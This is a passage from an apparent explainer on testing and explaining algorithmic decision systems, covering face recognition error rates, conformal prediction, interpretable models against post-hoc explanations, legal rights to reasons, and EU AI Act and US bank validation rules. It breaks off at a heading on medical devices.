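Cybergenetics replies that counting errors is too simple. A ratio just below 1 is almost neutral, while the ratios in this case were smaller than one in 70 million. Swofford and colleagues agree that error rates alone don't fully describe a method that produces ratios. But a court needs to see how extreme the seven wrong ratios were to know whether the program ever gives such an extreme ratio by mistake.

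### Face recognition and image quality

How well face recognition works also depends on the conditions of the case. The software compares a photograph with a database and returns anyone whose similarity score is above a threshold the system's owner chooses. It can miss someone who is in the database or return a match for someone who is not.

The best systems rarely do either with good photographs, and they keep improving. ID Tech Wire reported that the most accurate algorithm in one NIST evaluation was substantially more accurate than those in previous years. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's identification tests, including a search of 12 million identities, and had cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

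Suppose that, in such a test, a system misses 0.2% of the people who are in the database and returns a match for 0.1% of those who are not. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. If half of the people police search for are in the database, about 99.9% of matches are correct. If only one in 100 is, the figure is 91%. Both calculations assume photographs like those in the test, but a still from a shop's security camera is rarely as good. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed the low error rates of the time to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

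In an earlier edition, NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor-quality images. For at least 5% of images, the scores of true and false matches were too similar to tell apart, so a person had to decide.

Newer face recognition software can match many photographs that older versions could not. Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, compares algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one of those gave a score that 48% of pairs of different people would reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. How hard a case is therefore depends on the software version as well as the photograph, so each new version needs its own ranking of cases by difficulty.

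Testers can use software that rates image quality to arrange photographs by difficulty. NIST checks such ratings by discarding the lowest-rated photographs and seeing whether the share of missed matches falls. In a small illustration on its slides, three of eight photographs fail to match. After the three lowest-rated are discarded, one of the remaining five fails. The ratings help, but the photograph that still fails has the third-highest rating of the eight, and one of the discarded photographs matched easily. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) covers NIST's evaluation of software that looks for specific defects in an image.

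Sometimes an ordinary fact about the case should outweigh any error rate. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face recognition match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to such errors by March 2026. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran, but even a very low rate would not have justified ignoring the footage.

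### Conformal prediction

All the methods so far measure how often a system is right in some group. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, instead gives each case a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct answer.

Suppose the agency has a model that divides claims into three kinds: accurate, mistaken and fraudulent. For each claim, it gives a probability for each kind. The agency wants its sets to contain the true answer at least 80% of the time, so the permitted error rate, α (alpha), is 0.2. It takes nine claims that played no part in training and whose true answers it knows. These are the calibration set. For each one, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the true answer, and lists the results from highest to lowest:

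0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10.

With n calibration claims, the agency counts down to position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8, or 8, and the eighth number is 0.30. The set for each new claim therefore includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the claimant's claim a probability of 0.07 for accurate, 0.33 for mistaken and 0.60 for fraudulent, her set is "mistaken or fraudulent". Fraud has the highest probability, but the agency cannot rule out an honest mistake at this level of confidence.

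The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Imagine adding the new claim to the list, using the probability of its true answer, which nobody knows yet. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being in the top eight, and if it is, its true answer has a probability of at least 0.30 and is in the set. In general,

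P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This works with any model, although a poor one will produce larger and less useful sets. It requires that the calibration claims and the new claim be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A distribution shift can break this condition.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the calibration set. With nine claims, the agency cannot guarantee a rate above 90% unless every prediction set includes all three answers. The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the agency might have drawn, so an unlucky set of nine could give a much lower rate. With 1,000 calibration claims, the rate would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

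### Why the guarantee does not reach each person

The guarantee is also an average over people. A method that gave every claimant the set "honest" would meet a 90% target by being right about 95% of claims, yet it would be wrong about every fraud. Sets that contain the true answer for 90% of all claimants might do so for 92% of people with regular earnings but only 72% of those with irregular earnings.

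The agency can fix a known difference like this by calibrating separately for each group, which gives it a guarantee for people with irregular earnings as a class. But it must choose the groups in advance, and each one needs enough calibration claims, so the agency again has to trade relevance against sample size.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every possible combination of recorded facts. In the early 2010s, Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions when the facts include finely varying quantities such as exact income. In that case, the calibration set almost certainly contains nobody whose facts exactly match the claimant's. Without further assumptions, the method has to allow for the possibility that people exactly like her differ from everyone whose facts are almost the same.

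A trivial method meets the requirement by ignoring the claim and listing every possible answer 80% of the time and no answers the other 20%. Each person's true answer then has an 80% chance of being in the set, but the set gives no information about the person. The proofs show that no method with a guarantee for everyone can do substantially better. If the method predicts a number, such as next year's income, its ranges must be infinitely wide on average.

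Assumptions can make useful guarantees possible. The agency might assume that the risk of fraud changes only gradually with income, so it can learn about her from people with slightly different incomes. This is often reasonable, but it could be false at the income where a benefit rule starts to apply. Even a guarantee for everyone with the same recorded facts as her would cover both honest people and frauds whose files look the same.

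### What the agency can honestly tell the claimant

A statement about her claim could read:

> Version 4 of the screen flagged your claim. In our test, the screen flagged 340 claims from people who, like you, have irregular earnings, and 40 of those claims (12%) were fraudulent. The 95% confidence interval is 9% to 16%. Among flagged claims from all claimants, 30% were fraudulent. We had too few claims from people who had also moved house to give a separate figure. The flag is a reason to check your claim, but it does not show that you did anything wrong.

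The statement names the version and the group, and gives the claimant the figures she needs to argue that another group is more relevant. It does not give the probability that she committed fraud, which would be 12% only if nothing else the agency knows about her changed it.

The caseworker can then add evidence about the claim itself. Suppose she finds a bank payment that the claimant did not declare, and earlier investigations found such payments in 60% of fraudulent claims and 3% of honest ones. The payment has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds of fraud from 40 to 300 to 800 to 300, a probability of about 73%. If honest people with irregular earnings forget to declare payments more often, say 15% of the time, the ratio is only 4 and the probability is about 35%. Both calculations assume that the payment is new information. If the model had already used the bank records to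 produce the flag, the caseworker would be counting the same evidence twice.

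## Can test results stand in for an explanation?

The agency's statement gives the flagged claimant test results for people like her, but it doesn't identify which facts in her file raised the score. For that she would need an explanation, an account of how the system got from her recorded facts to its output. Some models are interpretable, meaning people can follow the whole calculation. Others are black boxes, either because the calculation is too complicated to follow or because the owner keeps it secret. Developers often add a second program that produces explanations of a black box's outputs after the fact. Researchers disagree about whether good test results can substitute for an explanation.

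### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

One of the main arguments for relying on tests comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. Some treatments with convincing explanations have failed. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that it was false.

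Some philosophers argue that test results can stand in for an explanation in medicine. They reason that medical knowledge of causes is patchy, that trials can show something works without such knowledge, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain means more missed diagnoses. They still want more than a good average score. They would limit each system to the task it was tested on, try it on data from varied settings, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking it in use.

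The comparison with drugs is weaker for loans. A patient takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a lender uses a model to protect itself. A trial showing that the model reduces the lender's losses gives a rejected applicant little reason to accept the decision.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. They thought thorough testing, inside and outside the hospital where a system was developed, was a more direct way to earn trust and find bias, so they opposed making explanations a condition of clinical use. Testing can find bias only if testers report results separately for each group and site, since a single average would hide it. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar warning from Babic and colleagues, who say that after-the-fact explanations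 give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how a black-box system works.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose that regulators accept a system that is "valid" but opaque, provided it is tested before and after launch and independently audited, with liability for harm and human oversight in sensitive uses. They argue that explaining complex models can be costly and misleading, whereas validation checks outcomes and gives regulators a clear standard. They also say that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and that developers should provide explanations where the cost is reasonable.

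In their proposal, validation mainly means ensuring reliable, consistent and robust outputs. ImpactPro's accurate forecasts of spending could have met that standard while understating Black patients' needs. Regulators would also have to require evidence that the output measures what the decision depends on.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a more general theory of when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output. It builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which Durán wrote with Nico Formanek, compares this to relying on an espresso machine. A good cup today is a reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made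 it by luck.

Computational reliabilism applies this idea to software. It assumes that outputs are credible when a reliable process produces them, and that people can recognise such a process by signs outside the algorithm. Durán calls these signs reliability indicators and groups them into three types: technical performance, a sound connection to scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and testing.

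A study of faces shows why the first type is not enough. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. The network distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that the result still gave no reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal, because nothing connected facial features to accepted knowledge about crime. Listing the features the network used would not have supplied that connection.

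The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a harder problem for reliabilism. A system that is nearly always right may occasionally make an error so serious that people should stop trusting it, even though the error hardly changes its average accuracy. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds by separating random faults from systematic ones. If the same serious error appears when someone runs the system again, it is probably systematic, and investigators should look for an inadequate, incorrect or missing reliability indicator. A fixed formula like the fraud screen will almost always repeat its errors, so the benefits agency would learn more from examining the reliability indicators than from rerunning the system.

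One of Durán's examples also shows the value of reasons. NarxCare, software that assesses the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Durán treats this as a missing indicator, since nobody had checked whether the software could tell whom a prescription was for. But if someone had shown her the prescriptions behind the score, she could have spotted the mistake immediately.

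Other philosophers doubt that reliability can settle whom to believe when a doctor and a model disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the answer can depend on how broadly people define the task. For instance, a model might beat doctors on average across all patients but do worse than them on patients with a rare complication. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that any assessment of reliability has to include the people using the system and the ethical stakes.

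### Interpretable models from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the choice between an unexplained black box and an explained one. Rudin argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income. Rudin also argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are.

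Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, for 130 entries and 3% for three.

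More recent studies find that interpretable models sometimes predict less well. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUROC of 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900. This means that if each person who had the outcome were paired with one who didn't, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly per 1,000. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a system for allocating donated kidneys on 21,574 past cases. The system uses interpretable models where it can and a more complex model for the remaining cases. The paper reports a modest loss of predictive power, and suggests that the complex model may capture patterns in some of the remaining cases that the simpler models miss.

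Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she proposes requiring sellers to report how well interpretable models perform. The weaker rule seems easy to justify because it would show buyers the size of any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, a small test could not establish that two models are equally accurate.

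The other argument for interpretable models is that reading a model can reveal errors that a test would miss. In an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. That was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The predictions would therefore have been accurate on a holdout test. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

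Defenders of testing reply that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it hadn't been tested for. They are right, but patients could have died in a trial before anyone found the problem, while a doctor could have found it beforehand by reading the model.

### Explanations need testing too

Some explanations would not have exposed the asthma problem. For images, developers often use saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why the animal might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. The two maps look almost the same. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a study of chest X-rays in which saliency maps were consistently worse than radiologists at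 locating signs of disease.

Two methods are commonly used to explain a model's decisions on records such as loan applications. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and a baseline among the recorded facts. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but the methods ranked them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. An average of the two rankings would not represent a consensus between the methods.

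LIME's explanations can also change from one run to the next because it chooses the altered copies at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as those of one version of SHAP.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that many methods compute different quantities, so comparing them is informative only if they share a baseline and other settings. The choice of baseline can change the main reason given for refusing a loan.

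Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is 10% or more, as estimated by a model. An applicant spends 45% of her income on debt payments, has been in her job for eight months and has an estimated risk of 14%. The lender compares her with two borrowers it approved. Borrower A spends 20% of income on debt payments and has been in the same job for five years. Borrower B spends 38% and has been in the same job for 20 years. The table shows the model's estimates as the lender replaces each borrower's facts with hers.

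| Facts replaced with the applicant's | Starting from Borrower A | Starting from Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9% |
| Debts only | 11% | 10% |
| Job history only | 7% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 14% |

The effect of her debts depends on whether the lender replaces them first or second, so the method averages the two:

effect of debts = ½ × [(debts only − none) + (both − job history only)].

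Starting from Borrower A, the average effect of debts is ½ × (5 + 7), or 6 percentage points, and the effect of job history is 2 points. Together they account for the full difference of 8 points. Starting from Borrower B, debts account for 1 point and job history for 4. Both calculations are exact, but the main reason for the same refusal is debts in the first and job history in the second.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses this calculation to find reasons for refusing credit, and averages the results over many approved applicants. With only these two borrowers, debts rank first, with 3.5 points against 3 for the next reason. The method does not check that the mixed cases are realistic, so it may rely on the model's estimates for combinations of facts that no real applicant has.

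Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' three most important features differed by at least one, and in 8% they had none in common. For example, one model's top three might include a person's sex while the other's did not. The version of SHAP used gave identical results on every run, so the differences came from the models. An accurate explanation of one model therefore does not show why another, equally accurate model would refuse the same person.

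Developers can test explanations much as they test models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations into a simple model and measures how well it predicts. If the inputs are unrelated, one standard method provably gives the best summary of the black box among those that add up separate effects. With typical correlations between inputs, explanations lost only 1–2% of R², a measure of fit. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations can be a good alternative to Rudin's approach. But this test measures how well explanations work across many cases, so an individual applicant could still get a misleading one.

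### True reasons and unwarranted conclusions

Mukundan and colleagues argue that even a perfect explanation is not enough, because it shows how the model reached its output but not whether the output means what the institution says it means. An explanation of a hiring model's output may show exactly which facts lowered an applicant's score, but neither that explanation nor good test results establish that those facts indicate a lack of integrity.

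They use a standard result from statistics to show how a transparent model can mislead. Suppose an outcome Y depends on two facts, X₁ and X₂, with true weights β₁ and β₂. If a modeller leaves out X₂, the weight b₁ that the model gives X₁ becomes

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) ÷ Var(X₁).

The last fraction is the average rise in X₂ for each extra unit of X₁. Suppose that each house move adds 1 percentage point to the risk of default, and each point on a scale of income instability adds 4 percentage points. If people score half a point higher on instability, on average, for every extra move, a model without data on instability will add 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points, per move. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that moving house had raised her estimated risk. But two of those three percentage points reflect unstable income, and she might have moved for a secure, well-paid job.

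The model's forecasts may still be accurate on average, so Mukundan and colleagues do not say the lender must stop using the model. They say the institution, not the applicant, should have to prove whatever it claims about her. It would do this in a "Validity Case", a document that states each claim, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence supports. In the hiring example, the employer would have to drop its claim about diligence, even from the standard reasons it gives for rejection.

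They also base this duty on dignity and autonomy. People should have an effective opportunity to challenge what an institution says about them, without having to disprove a hidden trait. This is the strongest argument against giving people only test results. Someone who sees only an error rate can question the system in general, but cannot tell which conclusion about herself she needs to answer.

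### What the law requires

European and US law often give refused applicants a right to reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

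In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company using automated credit scoring must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person scored can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

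The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

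The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is less certain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main obligations for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not postponed still took effect in August. Article 86 is separate from the postponed obligations, but it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so a lender might argue that nobody can use the right until the high-risk rules apply.

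In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must reflect the factors that the lender actually considered, but the official commentary lets a lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how it counted against the applicant. The commentary also lets lenders find reasons by comparing an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. As the example of the two borrowers shows, that choice can change the main reason.

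In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, mainly those on discrimination. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so the bureau could not abolish it by changing the regulation.

### Two answers to a refused applicant

Suppose the applicant with an estimated risk of 14% asks why the lender refused her. One answer could give reasons:

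> Our model estimated a 14% chance that you would default, and we lend only when the estimate is below 10%. We recorded your debt payments as 45% of your income and your time in your job as eight months. These two facts raised your estimate the most, compared with applicants we approved. If your debt payments had been 20% of your income and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 7% and we would have approved the loan.

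Another could give test evidence:

> Version 3 of our model estimated a 14% chance that you would default, and we lend only when the estimate is below 10%. To test the model, we approved 400 applicants chosen by lottery from those with estimates between 12% and 16%. Of these, 52 (13%) defaulted, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 17%. Among the 60 who had been in their jobs for less than a year, five (8%) defaulted, with an interval of 3% to 18%.

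The lottery avoids the problem of selective labels.

| | Reasons | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What she can correct | A wrong debt figure or job date | Nothing, unless she also asks for her file |
| What she can contest | Whether those facts should count against her | Whether the model works for people like her |
| What she can learn | What might have changed the result | How often people with similar estimates default |

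Suppose the lender's records include a car loan that she has already repaid, and her debt payments are really 20% of her income. The first answer lets her find the mistake and get the loan. The second does not help her find it, and its figures describe people with estimates of around 14%, when hers should have been 7%.

If the records are correct, the second answer may help her more. Of the borrowers with new jobs, 8% defaulted, which is below the lender's limit of 10%. With so few cases, the true rate could still be 14% or higher, but she has grounds to ask for a manual review or a larger test. The first answer doesn't show that the model may overestimate the risk for people who recently changed jobs.

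The first answer could also lead her to expect too much. Her estimate may not fall to 7% if she uses her savings to pay off her debts, because the model may count savings too. Neither answer shows that a short time in a job is a good reason to refuse someone. To show that, the lender would need evidence about why people in new jobs default and whether the same explanation is likely to apply to her.

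The first answer alone comes much closer to meeting the legal requirements in Europe and the United States. The lender can also check part of it before sending it, by changing the debt figure to 20%, rerunning the model and confirming that the estimate falls to 7%. It is harder to check that debts were the main reason, because that depends on which borrowers the lender chose for comparison.

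## What testing do regulators and standards bodies require?

The EU's AI Act requires testing of systems it classes as high-risk. US bank regulators publish guidance on testing models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software can be sold. Laws that require lenders to give refused applicants reasons don't specify how well the lender's model must work.

| | EU AI Act (stand-alone systems) | US bank guidance | FDA (medical devices) |
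|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The provider | The bank, or experts it hires | The manufacturer |
| What they must show before use | Consistent performance, against thresholds chosen beforehand | Sound design and acceptable performance, with exceptions for urgent needs | Equivalence to a device already on sale, or safety and effectiveness |
| Numerical threshold | None; the provider chooses | None; the bank chooses | None in general; sometimes one for a particular device |
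| Who checks the testing | The provider itself, except for some biometric systems | People independent enough to be objective | FDA reviewers |
| After a change | New assessment if the change is substantial | The bank decides | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a pre-agreed plan covers it |
| Cost of failure | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None for ignoring the guidance itself | No permission to sell, or a recall |

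### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. The benefits agency's fraud screen would probably count too, because the Act covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Most of the testing duties fall on the provider, and an agency that builds its own screen is both the provider and the deployer.

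Under *Article 9* of the amended Act, the provider must test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. One reasonable version for the fraud screen would be 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 12%. The screen would meet this threshold for all honest claims, where the agency's interval ended at 10.6%, but would fail it for people with irregular earnings, whose interval ran from 27% to 33%. Article 9 lets the provider decide which groups the threshold applies to. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

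*Article 10* requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people and places concerned, and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring construct validity. Under this rule, the developers of a system like ImpactPro would have had to write down that they were treating health spending as a measure of health need. Writing this down would not have tested the assumption, but it would have let a reviewer question it.

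*Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout its life, but gives no figure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after launch, its outputs can influence the data it later trains on, and the provider must reduce the risk of biased outputs as far as possible. This is relevant to a fraud screen, which determines whom the agency investigates and therefore whose fraud it discovers.

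Testing error rates by ethnicity or disability requires data that European law usually restricts. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, allows deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to use such data under strict conditions to find and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. For deployers this is optional, so the amendment does not oblige an agency to measure its error rate for disabled claimants.

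### Who checks the provider's testing?

For most stand-alone systems, nobody outside the company checks compliance before launch. Under *Article 43*, providers of hiring, credit and benefits systems assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

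The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers can use internal control only if they have applied officially recognised technical standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess compliance. Under *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

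Manufacturers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying recognised standards. To use that option, the manufacturer must also apply standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The July amendment clarifies that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product rules protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, including those on testing.

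The provider must assess a system again after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The plan for a fraud screen should list the stress tests that each retrained version must pass. For most stand-alone systems, however, the provider both writes and approves the plan.

Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms. Each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies, so the benefits agency might face no fine.

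### Later dates, and systems already in use

The amendment postponed the testing duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late, and argued that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably.

A system that reaches the market before the duties apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model. For example, a software company that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could sell it for years without the tests that a competitor launching in January 2028 must carry out. Because a significant redesign would end the exemption, the company also has a reason not to improve the model,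 even as the mix of applicants and the economy change.

The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of when they were introduced. The benefits agency could therefore run an older fraud screen for more than two and a half years after the general compliance date before the screen had to meet Article 9.

### Harmonised standards

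Providers will get most of the practical detail from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it matches the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, a system that complies with a listed standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity". An authority that believes the system breaks the law then has to disprove its compliance. In its standardisation request, the Commission says the presumption applies only to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the listed standards cover.

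The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations drafting the standards, explains that it mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider can use it to organise its testing, documentation and record-keeping, but following it does not ensure that the fraud screen's false positive rate is acceptable.

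The standards on accuracy and robustness are much less advanced, and their part numbers have changed. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, shows that both topics used to belong to Part 2 of a draft called EN 18229. A later DIN entry keeps "accuracy and robustness" in the title of Part 2 but describes its contents as transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5, and DIN lists both as projects begun on 4 August 2026. Part 2 may therefore contain no accuracy requirements, despite its title.

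That start date leaves 16 months until the duties apply to stand-alone systems. In that time, the committee has to draft, consult on and approve the standards, and the Commission has to review them. The risk management standard is further along, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May. Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is unlikely to specify what false positive rate the benefits agency should accept, because it also has to cover uses such as exam marking and credit scoring.

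### Models in US banks

Bank regulators have written about model testing for much longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which became the standard reference for validating models in finance. In April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps the three parts of validation from SR 11-7.

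The first is conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. At a lender, they might ask whether the model attributes defaults to house moves when the real cause is unstable income. Where theory offers little help, they can compare the model with others or use interpretability measures.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. In the lender's lottery, for example, 13% of applicants with estimated default risks of around 14% defaulted. Without a lottery, the bank faces the problem of selective labels, and SR 26-2 contains no guidance on how to correct for it.

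Finally, in ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. All three parts rely on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

The new guidance, SR 26-2, gives banks more discretion than the old guidance, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year and expected validators to have no stake in whether a model passed. SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank, and regulators now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it. They still expect independence and warn about conflicts of interest. SR 26-2 also covers fewer models. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly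 evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not a language model that reads loan applications, although regulators still expect the bank's general risk controls to cover the language model.

Banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring SR 26-2, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI.

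A bank that follows SR 26-2 closely may still not protect its applicants, because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant costs the lender a little interest, but the applicant may lose a home. If such refusals are rare or fall on a small group, they might hardly affect the bank's measure of risk. Consumer and anti-discrimination laws have to address the harm to applicants.

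### Medical devices in the United States

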